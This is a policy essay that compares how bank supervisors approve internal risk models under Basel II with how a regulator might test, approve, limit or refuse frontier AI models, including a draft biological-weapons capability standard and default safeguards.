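For example, a developer could write a threshold for dangerous capabilities by stating that it assesses whether its models provide significant help with biological weapons and applies suitable safeguards if they do. This covers the subject, but hardly any test result could contradict it.

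A standard that an application could fail would have to specify at least the capability, the test, the elicitation effort (the work a tester does to get a model's best performance), the pass mark, the treatment of uncertainty and the evidence to file. The draft below continues the earlier biological-weapons example, with illustrative figures. The developer is applying to have a model treated as under the threshold. If the application fails, the developer must use the safeguards for a model over the threshold.

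1. The developer must show that the model gives people with basic scientific training little help in planning how to produce a dangerous pathogen. The supervisor keeps a list of pathogens and chooses which ones to use in the test.
2. The developer assigns volunteers at random to two groups. One group has the model and the internet, and the other has only the internet. Both have 40 hours. Experts who don't know which group wrote a plan decide whether it would work.
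3. The developer tests the model with its refusals and filters switched off and with all the tools that customers will have. An outside team then spends four weeks trying to get better answers. If the team succeeds, the developer repeats the test using the team's methods.
4. The share of workable plans in the group with the model must be less than 10 percentage points above the share in the other group.
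5. The developer calculates an upper limit for this difference at 95% confidence. The upper limit, and not just the measured difference, must be below 10 points.
6. The developer files its test plan before the first volunteer starts. With the application it files every volunteer's plan, the experts' decisions, the records of how volunteers used the model, and the results of any earlier attempts at the test. If anything is missing, the application fails.

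Under the fifth clause, an application can fail because its study is too small. Suppose a developer recruits 50 volunteers for each group, and two people with only the internet produce workable plans, compared with four who have the model. The measured difference is 4 points, well under the maximum allowed, but the upper confidence limit is about 12 points by the usual approximation, so the application fails. With 200 volunteers in each group and the same success rates, the upper confidence limit falls to about 8 points, and the application passes.

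The supervisor therefore doesn't need to set a minimum number of volunteers. A developer with weak evidence has a reason to collect more, much as a bank with poor data must add a larger margin of conservatism. If the standard instead passed any model without a statistically significant effect, the developer would do best by recruiting as few volunteers as it could, because small studies rarely find significant effects.

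### What the rewritten requirement leaves arbitrary

The supervisor has to choose the 10-point limit, because it can't be derived from evidence about attacks. With a limit of 5 points, the study with 400 volunteers would have failed with the same results. The confidence level is also a choice. At 95%, a model whose true effect is exactly 10 points still has about a 5% chance of passing. A developer that tested ten such models would have roughly a 40% chance that at least one would pass, which is one reason to require it to file every attempt.

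A harder question for the supervisor is whether people in the internet-only comparison group may use other companies' AI models. If they may, a new model that is only as helpful as its competitors will show almost no effect, and each release will make the next one easier to approve. Without that access, a developer could fail for offering help that anyone can already get elsewhere. Better statistics won't settle this, because the answer depends on whether the supervisor wants to measure the danger of one model or the danger its release adds.

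The test also measures written plans, and even a workable plan must still be carried out to produce a weapon. People may fail in the laboratory despite a good plan, or overcome a poor one by getting help with each problem as it arises. A laboratory study would provide better evidence but would be slower and more expensive.

Banking standards contain arbitrary numbers too. The 90-day threshold for calling a late payment a default doesn't come from credit risk theory. The Basel Committee let supervisors use up to 180 days for some retail loans, and let one member country do the same for company loans during a five-year transition. An arbitrary figure can still work if applicants know it in advance and the supervisor applies it to all of them. Later defaults can show a bank supervisor that a figure was badly chosen, but an AI supervisor may have no comparable warning before a catastrophe.

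### China's tests before public release

China already applies numerical standards to generative AI before public release. Interim rules in force since August 2023 require companies to complete a safety assessment for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, and to file with the authorities through a system run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice the filing works much like a licence, because companies need it before they launch these services.

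In February 2024 TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a technical document called TC260-003 that states what the assessment must show. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded it in November 2025 and keeps the same general approach. The main tests in TC260-003 include these:

| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
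| The model's answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last two tests work well as a pair because a model that refused everything would pass the first but fail the second. The samples are also large enough to be useful. A model that gave unacceptable answers to 12% of all possible test questions would have only about a 3% chance of passing with a random sample of 1,000.

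The weak point is that the company chooses the questions. It builds its own bank of at least 2,000 and draws the sample from it, so it can improve its chances by writing easy ones. Officials can correct for this only by asking the model their own questions, which is why the draft above has the supervisor choose the pathogens.

The Chinese standards mainly concern content. They list 31 risks in five groups, which include violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringement of other people's rights. The pass marks suit these risks, since a regulator may tolerate 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 when most are offensive or politically unwelcome, but not when each could help someone make a weapon. The tests are run on the service as the public will use it, with its filters working, and don't measure what the underlying model could do for someone who bypassed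 those filters.

China's experience is therefore good evidence that officials can run a system of samples, pass marks and filings without stopping companies from releasing models. It provides little evidence about whether a pass mark can limit catastrophic risk. Critics of the system would add that the government also uses it for political censorship, so a country that copied the method would need to limit by law what its standards may cover.

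### Whether anyone can measure AI risk well enough

Frontier AI has no agreed measure of risk comparable to a default rate, so opponents of requiring approval can argue that standards would only make guesses legally binding.

Bank regulators once raised a similar objection to banks' own models. The Basel Committee's *Credit Risk Modelling* (1999) drew on a survey of 20 large banks, in 10 countries, that had built models of their whole loan portfolios. The Committee saw benefits in the models but did not think they were ready to be used to set capital requirements. Defaults were rare, so banks had too little data and filled the gaps with assumptions that they seldom tested. Users of a market price model can soon check its forecasts because they cover only a few days, but credit models forecast a year or more ahead, and testing them to the same standard would have taken "an impractical number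 of years of data". The Committee also found no commonly accepted way to verify the models' accuracy.

Five years later, Basel II let banks use their own estimates but not their whole portfolio models. The Committee had separated the parts of a model that banks could support with data from those they couldn't, but it had not solved the problem of validating a whole model.

An AI supervisor could do something similar by testing capabilities without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. The parallel has a serious limit, because a default probability is a component of the loss that regulators care about and the formula connects the two, while no accepted formula connects a 10-point difference between groups of volunteers to the number of people who might die. The draft requirement could therefore justify making a developer add safeguards, but passing it would be poor grounds for telling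 the public that a model is safe.

Standards can also start with process and evidence, which don't depend on a measure of risk. Much of Basel II works this way. It requires that the people who approve ratings be independent, that banks record overrides, and that written criteria be clear enough for an outsider to replicate the ratings. A supervisor could similarly require that the people who decide whether an AI model is under a threshold gain nothing from its release. The developer would have to record who overruled them and why if executives did so, and document each test well enough for an outside team to repeat it. An application could fail any of these requirements even if the supervisor and the developer disagreed about how dangerous the model was.

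Process standards would catch careless applications more reliably than dangerous ones. A developer could follow every procedure, keep excellent records and still release a model that it should have held back. The records would at least help the supervisor learn from that mistake, provided the harm was not too severe.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) also recommends starting with less than a full set of detailed rules. Lawmakers would first require developers to follow high-level principles, with specific rules on some subjects. Regulators and third parties would closely monitor how developers comply, governments would urgently build expertise, and the requirements would probably become more specific over time. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they can go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. On this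 view, the six-part draft could be premature, because it would commit the supervisor to one kind of volunteer study while researchers are still working out how to run such studies.

Their recommendation depends on several assumptions, and they accept that more rules might be preferable if these are wrong. Two of the assumptions are hard to combine: that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that they are nevertheless better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. The second may well be true, since criticising a test is usually easier than inventing one. But deciding whether a developer's safeguards are adequate takes more expertise than checking whether its upper limit is below 10 points. A supervisor that relies on principles before it has enough experts may accept whatever the developer proposes.

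A new supervisor could reduce this danger by first settling the parts of the draft least likely to go out of date. It could choose the capabilities, put the burden of uncertainty on the developer and specify the evidence to file. Each developer would then propose its own test and argue for a pass mark. The Committee took a similar approach to recession losses, where banks' methods were also immature. After a few rounds of applications, the supervisor could compare results from several developers and would have a better basis for setting a common pass mark.

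## Examining an application before permission is given

A supervisor has to approve or refuse a bank's model before anyone knows how well it will perform. The *Guidelines on the implementation, validation and assessment of Advanced Measurement* (2006) describe how European supervisors agreed to make this decision. They come from the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), through which the EU's national authorities coordinated their work.

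### One application through the European procedure

A bank with its headquarters in France and a subsidiary in Poland might want to use its own estimate of default probability, 0.5%, for the €1 billion loan book in the earlier example. This would reduce the capital it needs from €80 million to €55.7 million. The French authority would be the home supervisor and the Polish authority the host supervisor.

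Talks begin well before the bank applies. Once the group says it intends to apply, CEBS expects the home supervisor to coordinate everything. The French supervisor would normally examine models built at headquarters, while the Polish supervisor could examine local models and check how the subsidiary uses the central ones. The two supervisors also look for points on which they might disagree, because they will have little time to resolve disagreements later.

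The bank then assesses itself against the minimum requirements, lists the gaps and sets dates for closing them. The list gives the supervisor an easy way to test the bank's candour. If examiners later find a serious weakness that isn't on it, the bank either doesn't understand its own model or has chosen not to mention the problem.

The application file has five parts:

1. a cover letter asking for approval
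2. documentation of the rating systems, including a map showing which loans, companies and countries each model covers
3. a description of the controls, procedures and computer systems around the models
4. an implementation plan with dates, and a list of loans that will stay on the standardised approach
5. the self-assessment

An executive with authority to commit the bank signs the letter, which confirms that the file is a "true and fair summary". "True" means that nothing in it is false or misleading, and "fair" means that it omits no material fact. The file also lists every internal document that the bank considers relevant, so the supervisor knows what it can ask for, whereas an official reading a redacted framework under SB 53 has no such list.

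Supervisors also need to examine the loans a bank leaves on the standardised approach. A bank would gain most by using its own estimates only where they lower its capital requirement, so under the directive it was expected to extend them to nearly all its lending over time. In its consultation draft of January 2006, CEBS told supervisors to watch for banks using the exemptions to keep high-risk loans out of their models.

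Once the application is complete, supervisors have six months to reach a joint decision. According to the draft, they can't normally suspend this period, but if they discover that an essential part is missing, they may offer the bank a pause instead of rejecting the application. A bank therefore gains nothing by filing an incomplete application and waiting for the deadline, and a supervisor can't delay a complete one indefinitely by asking for more documents.

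During the six months, examiners assess the rating method and its documentation, the data, the bank's statistical tests, its governance and use of the ratings, and its computer systems. They can work from documents or visit the bank, and can use outside staff. On a visit, for example, an examiner could pick 50 borrowers who had stopped paying and check that the database records a default for each. Supervisors may also rely on work by the bank's internal auditors. But CEBS considered the bank's own validation a prerequisite, because without it no supervisor could approve a model at an acceptable risk.

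Before granting permission, the supervisors check what the bank's total capital requirement would be under all the methods it plans to use. They then issue one fully reasoned decision, which each authority puts into effect under its national law. If they can't agree, the home supervisor decides. The written reasons matter in later disputes because they record what the examiners accepted and on what evidence.

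EU law still gives supervisors six months to reach a joint decision on a banking group's application. The whole process takes far longer, because the six months exclude the preliminary talks and the three years for which a bank must already have used a broadly compliant rating system. When the requirement was new, until the end of 2009, supervisors could accept one year instead of three.

### The American trial period

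American regulators adopted their version of Basel II in December 2007 and made it compulsory for the largest banks. Each bank's board had to approve an implementation plan. The bank then had to complete a satisfactory parallel run of at least four consecutive quarters, during which it reported its capital under both the old and new rules. The old rules still determined how much capital it had to hold.

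The first banks left the parallel run in February 2014, more than six years after regulators adopted the rule. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave permission to eight groups, including JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Goldman Sachs. The financial crisis and the 2013 rewrite of the capital rules probably explain part of the delay. But the rule also set no maximum length for the parallel run, and a quarter counted toward it only if the bank met the requirements to its supervisor's satisfaction.

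The banks could tolerate such a long wait because they kept lending under the old rules. An AI developer that couldn't release anything until an official was satisfied would be in a much worse position. The nearest equivalent to the banks' arrangement would be to let the developer release models with the full set of safeguards while it waited for permission to use fewer.

### What the checks on a bank can expose

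Validation mainly guards against honest mistakes. People who build a model tend to trust the data and adjustments they used, and a colleague with no stake in the result is more likely to ask why the records start in a year when few companies failed. The six validation principles that CEBS adopted from the Basel Committee make the bank primarily responsible for showing that its estimates predict well, and require people independent of the validation's design to review it. The principles also state that no single method works for every portfolio.

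Backtesting illustrates the warning. Suppose the French bank estimates a default rate of 0.5% a year, which implies five defaults among its 1,000 borrowers, and 12 default. If borrowers defaulted independently and the estimate were correct, 12 or more defaults would occur about once in 200 years, so an examiner could reject the estimate with some confidence. But the Basel formula assumes that a weak economy harms many borrowers at once. Under its assumptions, a bank with a correct estimate of 0.5% would see 12 or more defaults in about one year out of nine.

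Examiners therefore need other evidence. They can have the bank compare its estimates with those of rating agencies or other lenders and explain any large differences. They can also ask how the bank handled data that contradicted its estimates. CEBS accepted that a forward-looking estimate might be lower than past default rates, but it required strong evidence from a bank that wanted to ignore some of its past data.

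Some portfolios, such as loans to governments, produce hardly any defaults to test against. CEBS did not exclude them, but it asked for more conservative estimates and a closer look at the model's design, the quality of the data and the bank's own use of the ratings. These allowances were for portfolios where nobody had enough data, and generally not for banks that had made too little effort to find it. An AI supervisor could use the same distinction. It could accept that no developer can supply a record of catastrophes and still expect evidence that any developer can gather, such as tests of whether its model helps people plan one.

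The use test guards against a bank showing its supervisor optimistic ratings while basing its loans on realistic ones. If the bank loses 45% on each default, a default probability of 0.5% means expected losses of €2.25 million a year on the €1 billion loan book, and a probability of 1% means €4.5 million. If the loan officers set interest rates to cover €4.5 million, they are using 1%, even if the bank reports 0.5% to its supervisor.

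CEBS allowed a bank's internal figures to differ from those behind its capital requirement, especially in pricing, if the bank documented and justified the differences. It expected a closer match when the bank assessed a borrower's credit. No internal figure should make the one used for capital "implausible". A bank that sincerely believes an optimistic estimate can pass the use test, because its loan officers will use that estimate too. CEBS acknowledged part of this weakness when it advised particular caution in relying on the test where defaults are rare.

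A parallel run mostly exposes practical failures. A model that worked on clean historical data may break down when a subsidiary reports late, or its capital figures may jump from one quarter to the next for no economic reason. The run also limits one kind of deception. A bank can adjust a model until it fits past defaults, but in a parallel run the bank files its figures before anyone knows the coming year's defaults.

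A four-quarter trial provides little evidence of whether the estimates are accurate, though. In the earlier example, a bank that claimed 0.5% when the true average was 1% would have about an even chance of getting reassuring results.

Supervisors still rely on validation and the use test. The consultancy Management Solutions (2026) reports that the European Central Bank strengthened its expectations for both when it updated its guide to internal models in June 2026. The change concerned counterparty credit risk, the risk that the other party to a trade fails to pay.

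### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a British mortgage bank that had grown quickly by borrowing in financial markets and selling bonds backed by its mortgages. Depositors supplied less than a quarter of its funding. On 29 June 2007 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's bank supervisor, told the bank it could use its own estimates of credit risk under Basel II.

A lender with few defaults could hold less capital if it had permission to use its own estimates. The 1988 accord gave most home loans a weight of 50%, so a £100,000 mortgage required £4,000 of capital. If a bank's own estimates produced a weight of, for example, 15%, the same mortgage would require £1,200. On 25 July Northern Rock announced that it would raise its interim dividend by about 30%, because it expected to have more capital than it needed.

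On 9 August the markets in which the bank borrowed froze. On 13 September the BBC reported that the bank had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The next day, 11 weeks after the FSA had approved the model, depositors queued outside the bank's branches to withdraw their money. The government nationalised the bank in February 2008.

The FSA had approved the model after judging how well Northern Rock estimated defaults and losses on its loans. The run came from funding risk, the danger that a bank can't renew its own borrowing when it falls due. A homeowner may take 25 years to repay a mortgage, but within months the bank has to repay the money it borrowed to fund it. Basel II's capital formula did not measure this risk, so even perfect default estimates would not have revealed it.

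The approval did not cause the run. Northern Rock had relied on market funding for years, and it cancelled the higher dividend before paying it. The FSA erred by letting a favourable judgement about one risk reduce the capital available against others before settling whether the bank's funding was safe. The House of Commons Treasury Committee similarly concluded in January 2008 that the FSA should not have let the bank weaken its balance sheet while the FSA was itself worried about liquidity, meaning banks' ability to raise cash.

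An AI supervisor could repeat this mistake by approving a developer's tests for biological weapons without checking how the developer's test machines are isolated. Executives might then treat the approval as a judgement on the company's overall safety and spend less on containment. The supervisor could reduce this danger by listing the risks it had not examined in its decision. Before signing, it should also ask what the developer plans to relax once it has permission.

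In 2010 the FSA fined three former Northern Rock executives over arrears figures that left out loans on which the bank was preparing to repossess the home. The fines concerned the bank's reported arrears, not its Basel II model, but tracing a sample of unpaid loans through the records is an obvious way to look for such omissions.

### Applying the checks to an AI developer

Under the use test, an examiner would check whether an AI developer's framework governed its past release decisions. For each of the last four releases, the examiner could request the dated test results, the name of the person who decided the model was under a threshold, and proof that the promised safeguards were working on launch day. Test results dated after the release decision would show that the framework didn't govern it.

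The most persuasive evidence would be a decision the framework changed, such as a postponed launch or an extra filter. If a framework has never changed a release, it may be ineffective, or the models may have been well under its thresholds. The examiner could ask which release came closest to being changed and read what staff wrote to each other about it at the time.

A supervisor could check a developer's risk estimates against its sales claims, as it might check a bank's against its loan prices. If a developer tells the supervisor that a model gives hackers little help, but tells security firms that the model finds software flaws better than their own experts do, it is using two sets of estimates. Both statements could be true, because the model might be good at finding flaws and poor at exploiting them, but the developer should have to show this.

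For independent validation, people outside the model team would repeat a sample of the tests and try to draw out abilities the team missed. Developers already pay for some such outside work. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) list evaluations by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, which test for dangers such as deception and hacking. They find little evidence that outside checks cover a company's governance or its compliance with its own framework.

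Gomez and colleagues suggest that an internal audit team reporting to the board could help fill this gap. The team could see material that a company would hesitate to show outsiders, but its members would depend on the company for their jobs. An AI supervisor could follow the European approach to banks by reading the internal auditors' reports and relying on parts of their work, while repeating enough of that work to judge whether it is reliable.

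AI developers could do a parallel run if strict safeguards took the place of the banks' standardised approach. Suppose a developer proposes a new test for whether a model is under the threshold for biological weapons. During the trial, the developer keeps the filters meant for dangerous models on every release, whatever the new test finds. It files each result before an outside team tries to get dangerous help from the same model with the filters off. If the team succeeds with a model that the test cleared, the supervisor learns that the test is unreliable before anyone has depended on it.

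Such a trial would have to last for a set number of releases, because four quarters might include only two or three new models. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that major releases occur roughly every 110 days. At that pace, four releases would take more than 14 months. The supervisor could save time by having the developer run the test on older models whose abilities researchers already know, but the evidence would be weaker because the developer could adjust the test until it gave the known answers.

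New companies would struggle to meet any requirement for past use. At one release every 110 days, an established developer would have about ten releases in three years of experience, while a new developer has no experience to show. The new developer could keep the strict safeguards until it had built up a record, which would be safe but would favour established companies.

An approval regime also needs a way to handle emergencies. *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle*, by former bank regulator Shannon Kelly, describes guidance on model risk that American bank regulators issued in April 2026. The guidance covers the models that banks use in their business generally, and it allows a bank to start using a model before validation is complete in some circumstances, such as "an urgent business need". Kelly gives the example of replacing a model that is deteriorating fast.

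An AI developer might similarly need to install a better filter the day after someone defeats the old one, and it shouldn't have to wait for an examiner's approval. But an exception for business needs would be far too broad, because AI companies are racing to release their next models. An exception limited to changes that only add safeguards would cover the emergencies.

### Government testing without the power to refuse

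Governments already test some AI models before release, if the developer agrees. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has voluntary agreements with major developers. It tests for national security risks, mainly cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work.

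President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* added a second voluntary arrangement on 2 June 2026. The order gave officials 60 days to design the arrangement and set up classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", early users whom the government helps select.

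A May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release, and considers the institutions it creates significant even though participation is voluntary.

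The order's section on frontier models gives officials no power to refuse a model. The order states that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This does not prevent Congress from creating such a requirement by law.

As in the EU, a developer may release its model even if the examiners haven't finished. If government testers find a serious flaw on day 29, they can tell the developer and urge it to wait. Many developers would probably listen, since ignoring a government warning could hurt them in court and lose them public contracts. The arrangement is weakest when the flaw would take a long time to fix and a competitor is about to release a similar model.

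The 2026 order also covers much less than an examination of a framework would. It concentrates on cyber capabilities and doesn't require officials to check whether the developer has followed its own procedures or how well it contains models during testing. The government may share its assessments with developers and researchers, but the order doesn't provide for a published decision with reasons. A state attorney general trying to enforce a framework may therefore never learn what federal testers found.

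Voluntary testing goes further than the European bank procedure in one respect, because the testers work directly with the product, whereas bank examiners spend much of their time on documents and controls. An AI supervisor would also need to test models directly, since a developer with excellent records can still miss something its model can do. The supervisor could use the experience that agencies are gaining from voluntary tests.

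### Months of review and weeks between releases

Opponents of approval argue that AI develops too fast for it. The table compares several review periods with the 110-day interval between major releases. The interval dates from 2024, and if developers now release models more often, the percentages should be higher.

| Length of review | Where the figure comes from | Share of the interval between releases |
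|---|---|---|
| 14 days | What some in the AI industry wanted in the 2026 order | 13% |
| 30 days | Maximum access in the signed order | 27% |
| 90 days | Maximum access in the May draft | 82% |
| About 183 days | The EU's six months for a joint decision on a bank's model | 166% |

A review that takes longer than the interval between releases wouldn't necessarily make releases less frequent. If examiners worked on several models at once, a developer that applied every 110 days could still release a model every 110 days, but each one would reach the public six months after it was ready. The supervisor would be reviewing one or two of that developer's models at any time, or about eight models in total if it oversaw five such developers.

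A six-month delay would still harm developers and users. By the time a developer received permission, it would often have a better model ready, and competitors outside the supervisor's jurisdiction might have released theirs. Users would also wait longer for improvements, including better safeguards. A bank suffers no comparable loss while it waits for capital permission, because it can still make the same loans.

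A 30-day review may be too short. In the draft standard for biological weapons in the previous section, an outside team spends four weeks trying to get better answers from the model, which would take up nearly all of that time. The developer could arrange this work before applying, but unless the examiners took part at that stage, they would have to trust a team they hadn't chosen or watched.

Supporters of approval can reply that the supervisor could approve the framework instead of each model. In bank approval, the supervisor likewise examines the rating system, and the bank then makes thousands of loans without asking permission for any of them. At the 2024 pace, a two-year approval of a framework would cover six or seven major releases, so one six-month examination could replace six or seven.

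Gomez and colleagues' comparison of audits supports this approach. They judge that audits of individual models give the most direct evidence of dangerous abilities but go out of date fastest, cost the most and interfere most with releases. Governance audits, which cover matters such as who can stop a release, stay useful for longer and cause little delay. These ratings are judgements about internal audits, not measurements, but the reasons behind them also apply to outside examiners. A new way of tricking a model can make last month's safety test obsolete, while a company's rules about who approves a release change less often.

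The comparison with loans is imperfect because one bad loan rarely ruins a large bank, while one badly judged AI model might be enough to cause a catastrophe. A new model may also have abilities that nobody considered when the supervisor approved the framework, so a developer with a two-year permission could follow every approved procedure and still miss the danger.

European bank supervisors dealt with a milder version of this problem when a bank extended its ratings to new classes of loans after the first approval. In its January 2006 draft, CEBS let them rely on ordinary supervision, require the bank to tell them when it was ready to use its ratings for another class, or require explicit permission before it did so.

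An AI supervisor could let a developer make ordinary releases by notifying it and filing the test results, but require explicit permission for the first model to cross a capability threshold and for any model with abilities that the approved tests don't cover. Most releases would then face little delay, and the supervisor could reserve long examinations for the models where a mistake could do the most harm.

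Developers would have a strong reason to classify every model as ordinary, so the supervisor would have to run the classification tests itself or repeat the developer's. Thirty days of access might be enough for this narrower task, if the developer had to wait for the result.

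## Granting, limiting or refusing permission

After the examination, the supervisor can fully approve the bank's model, refuse it, or choose one of several options in between. A bank can carry on lending even if the supervisor refuses its model.

### The decisions open to a bank supervisor

The French bank in the earlier example wants to use a default probability of 0.5% for its €1 billion loan book. Suppose €400 million of the loans went to companies in an industry the bank entered recently, so it has few records there. The table shows how much capital the bank would need after each decision. The 20% in the third row is illustrative.

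| Decision | What the bank does | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Approve for the whole book | Uses its own estimate for all the loans | €55.7 million |
| Approve for part of the book | Uses its own estimate for €600 million and the standardised approach for the rest | €65.4 million |
| Approve with extra capital | Uses its own estimate, then adds 20% to the result | €66.8 million |
| Refuse | Uses the standardised approach for all the loans | €80.0 million |

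Partial approval is appropriate when a model's weakness affects only some of the bank's loans. Basel II allowed banks to introduce their ratings in stages, one class of loans or one subsidiary at a time, so partial approval is often a step in a longer plan. The supervisor should still ask for a date by which the bank will extend its ratings to the remaining loans, so that it doesn't stop at those where its own estimates lower its capital requirement.

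A supervisor can also approve a model on condition that the bank fixes a particular defect. Suppose the Polish subsidiary records defaults three months late. The supervisor could require the bank to fix the database before it uses the model, or let it use the model at once and allow a year for the repair. The first option is safer because the bank doesn't get its lower capital requirement until it has fixed the database. With the second, the supervisor has to press the bank to make the repair after already granting the lower requirement.

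The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, can approve a model but raise the capital figure it produces until the bank has corrected a weakness. The extra capital gives the bank a reason to correct it quickly. The supervisor only has to show that the evidence doesn't support the bank's estimate, without proving what the right estimate is.

The size of the addition is largely a judgement, though, and it can easily be too small. If the true default probability in the example is 1%, the bank needs €73.9 million, about €7 million more than it would hold with the 20% addition.

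A supervisor that can attach conditions is also tempted to avoid an argument by approving a poor model and requiring a long list of repairs. Before approving, the supervisor could ask whether it would still accept the model if the bank had made none of the repairs two years later. If not, the bank should make the repairs before using the model.

### What a refusal costs a bank

The Basel Committee required banks to get a supervisor's "explicit approval" to use internal ratings, but a bank that fails to get it keeps its licence, depositors and borrowers. In the example, the bank without approval holds €80 million of capital instead of €55.7 million.

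If shareholders expect a return of 10% a year and lenders would accept 4%, funding the extra €24.3 million with capital instead of debt costs the bank only about €1.5 million a year, or 0.15% of the loan book. The supervisor can therefore refuse a weak application without putting the bank out of business or cutting off its customers. The higher requirement stays in force while the supervisor decides, so delay costs the bank money but doesn't endanger depositors.

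A refusal can still hurt a bank that has planned on getting permission. In September 2023 Metro Bank, a British lender, told investors that its supervisor wanted more work on its application to use internal models for home loans, and that the bank no longer expected approval that year. Its shares fell sharply, and the next month it arranged a rescue package of new capital and refinanced debt. Metro Bank had other problems and kept serving customers throughout, but a supervisor in this position knows that its decision may frighten investors.

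### Basel II's transitional floors

For the first few years, the Basel Committee limited how much capital an approved bank could save by using its own estimates. It set a floor under the bank's capital at a percentage of what the 1988 accord would have required: 95% for the year from the end of 2006, 90% for the next and 80% for the one after. The 95% floor applied to banks using the foundation version for company loans, like the one in the example. Banks using the advanced version started a year later, at 90%.

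The 1988 accord also gave company loans a weight of 100%, so the old rule requires €80 million for this loan book. The floor applied to a bank's total requirement, so this example assumes these loans are the bank's whole business. In the first year it needs at least 95% of €80 million, or €76 million. Its model gives €55.7 million, which is €20.3 million too little. The bank multiplies this shortfall by 12.5 and adds the result, about €254 million, to its risk-weighted assets of €696 million. The total is €950 million, and 8% of that is €76 million.

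If the supervisor was wrong to approve the estimate of 0.5%, the floor limits the damage. The last column of the table is for a true default probability of 1%, at which the bank should hold €73.9 million.

| Period | Floor | Capital the bank must hold | Shortfall if the true probability is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year from the end of 2006 | 95% | €76.0 million | None |
| Year from the end of 2007 | 90% | €72.0 million | €1.9 million |
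| Year from the end of 2008 | 80% | €64.0 million | €9.9 million |
| After the floors end | None | €55.7 million | €18.2 million |

Floors help most against the largest errors. If the bank had won approval for an estimate of 0.1%, its model would give only €23.7 million, a shortfall of about €50 million. With an 80% floor it would hold €64 million, so the shortfall would be €9.9 million however low the estimate was. The floors also gave the supervisor three more years of defaults to check whether the estimate was plausible before the bank could use the full saving.

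Northern Rock would have had to wait for most of its saving too. In the earlier illustration, using its own estimates cut the capital required for a £100,000 mortgage from £4,000 to £1,200. Floors at Basel II's percentages would still have required £3,800, then £3,600, then £3,200. A bank that raises its dividend because of such an approval is paying out money that the floors still require it to hold.

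A floor also has drawbacks. A bank whose estimate of 0.5% is correct must hold up to €20 million more capital than its model requires. While the floor determines its requirement, the bank also saves no capital by lending to safer companies, because the 1988 accord gave all companies the same weight. It may then prefer riskier companies, which pay more interest.

The floor also keeps the old rule's gaps. The 1988 accord required no capital for loans to the governments of rich countries, so a floor set at 80% of the accord's requirement includes none for them either.

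The Committee expected floors tied to the 1988 accord to become impractical, since banks would have to keep calculating capital under an abandoned rule. It therefore allowed supervisors to set floors for individual banks afterwards, provided they disclosed them fully. It also said it was ready to keep the original floors beyond 2009 if problems emerged. Problems did emerge during the financial crisis, and the Committee extended the floors in July 2009. Its later agreement, Basel III, created a permanent floor.

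### Default safeguards for an AI developer

If the law bars a developer from releasing a model without permission, the developer may lose most of what it spent on the model after a refusal, and its competitors may pull ahead. An official who knows this will be reluctant to refuse, and developers will know it. The official will probably grant a series of approvals with conditions, including for applications that should have been refused.

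A law could make refusal easier by specifying default safeguards for any developer without permission. They might look like this:

1. The developer offers the model only through its own servers, to customers whose identity it has checked. It keeps filters against biological and hacking requests switched on and does not publish the model's weights.
2. An outside team chosen by the supervisor tests the model for four weeks before the first customer gets access, and again after every substantial change. If the team gets dangerous help through the filters, the developer must repair them before release.
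3. The developer stores the weights on machines without a direct internet connection, and two employees must approve any copy. It runs hacking tests on a separate network that shares no services with the rest of the company, watched by staff who can shut it down.

A developer with permission could replace some of these with its own measures, but developers would not need permission to release their models and earn money from them.

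Suppose a developer expects to earn $1 billion from a model in the 110 days before the next one replaces it. A refusal costs it the whole sum, apart from what its older models continue to earn. Under the defaults, the model goes on sale four weeks late and only to checked customers. If they account for perhaps 60% of the expected sales, the developer earns about $450 million. It would still fight the decision far harder than a bank would fight over 0.15% of a loan book, but it would have a product to sell in the meantime.

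Default safeguards would also give an AI supervisor options between granting and refusing permission, similar to those a bank supervisor has. If a developer had strong evidence about hacking but weak evidence about biological weapons, the supervisor could approve the developer's case on hacking and leave the biological filters in place for everyone.

As an equivalent of extra capital, a supervisor could add a penalty to a test result. In the draft standard for biological weapons, the study with 400 volunteers passed because its upper confidence limit was about 8 points, below the maximum of 10. A supervisor who doubted how the developer had recruited the volunteers could add 3 points, raising the result to about 11, and the application would fail until the developer ran a better study.

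Capital floors are harder to copy, because a supervisor can require 80% of a capital figure but can't calculate 80% of a set of filters, tests and locks. The supervisor could instead remove the default safeguards in stages, starting with those that the developer can restore quickly. It might let an approved developer widen access at its first release and drop the second round of outside testing at its third, but never let it relax the security of the model weights.

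If the approval turned out to be wrong, a developer running the model on its own servers could switch the filters back on within hours. It couldn't recall weights that thousands of people had downloaded, so permission to publish weights should come last, if at all.

### Objections to default safeguards

The most obvious objection is that the fallback would burden developers, some much more than others. A company that sells to large businesses already knows who its customers are, but one that offers a free chatbot to the public would lose most of its users. For a developer that publishes its model's weights, the fallback would amount to a ban on release.

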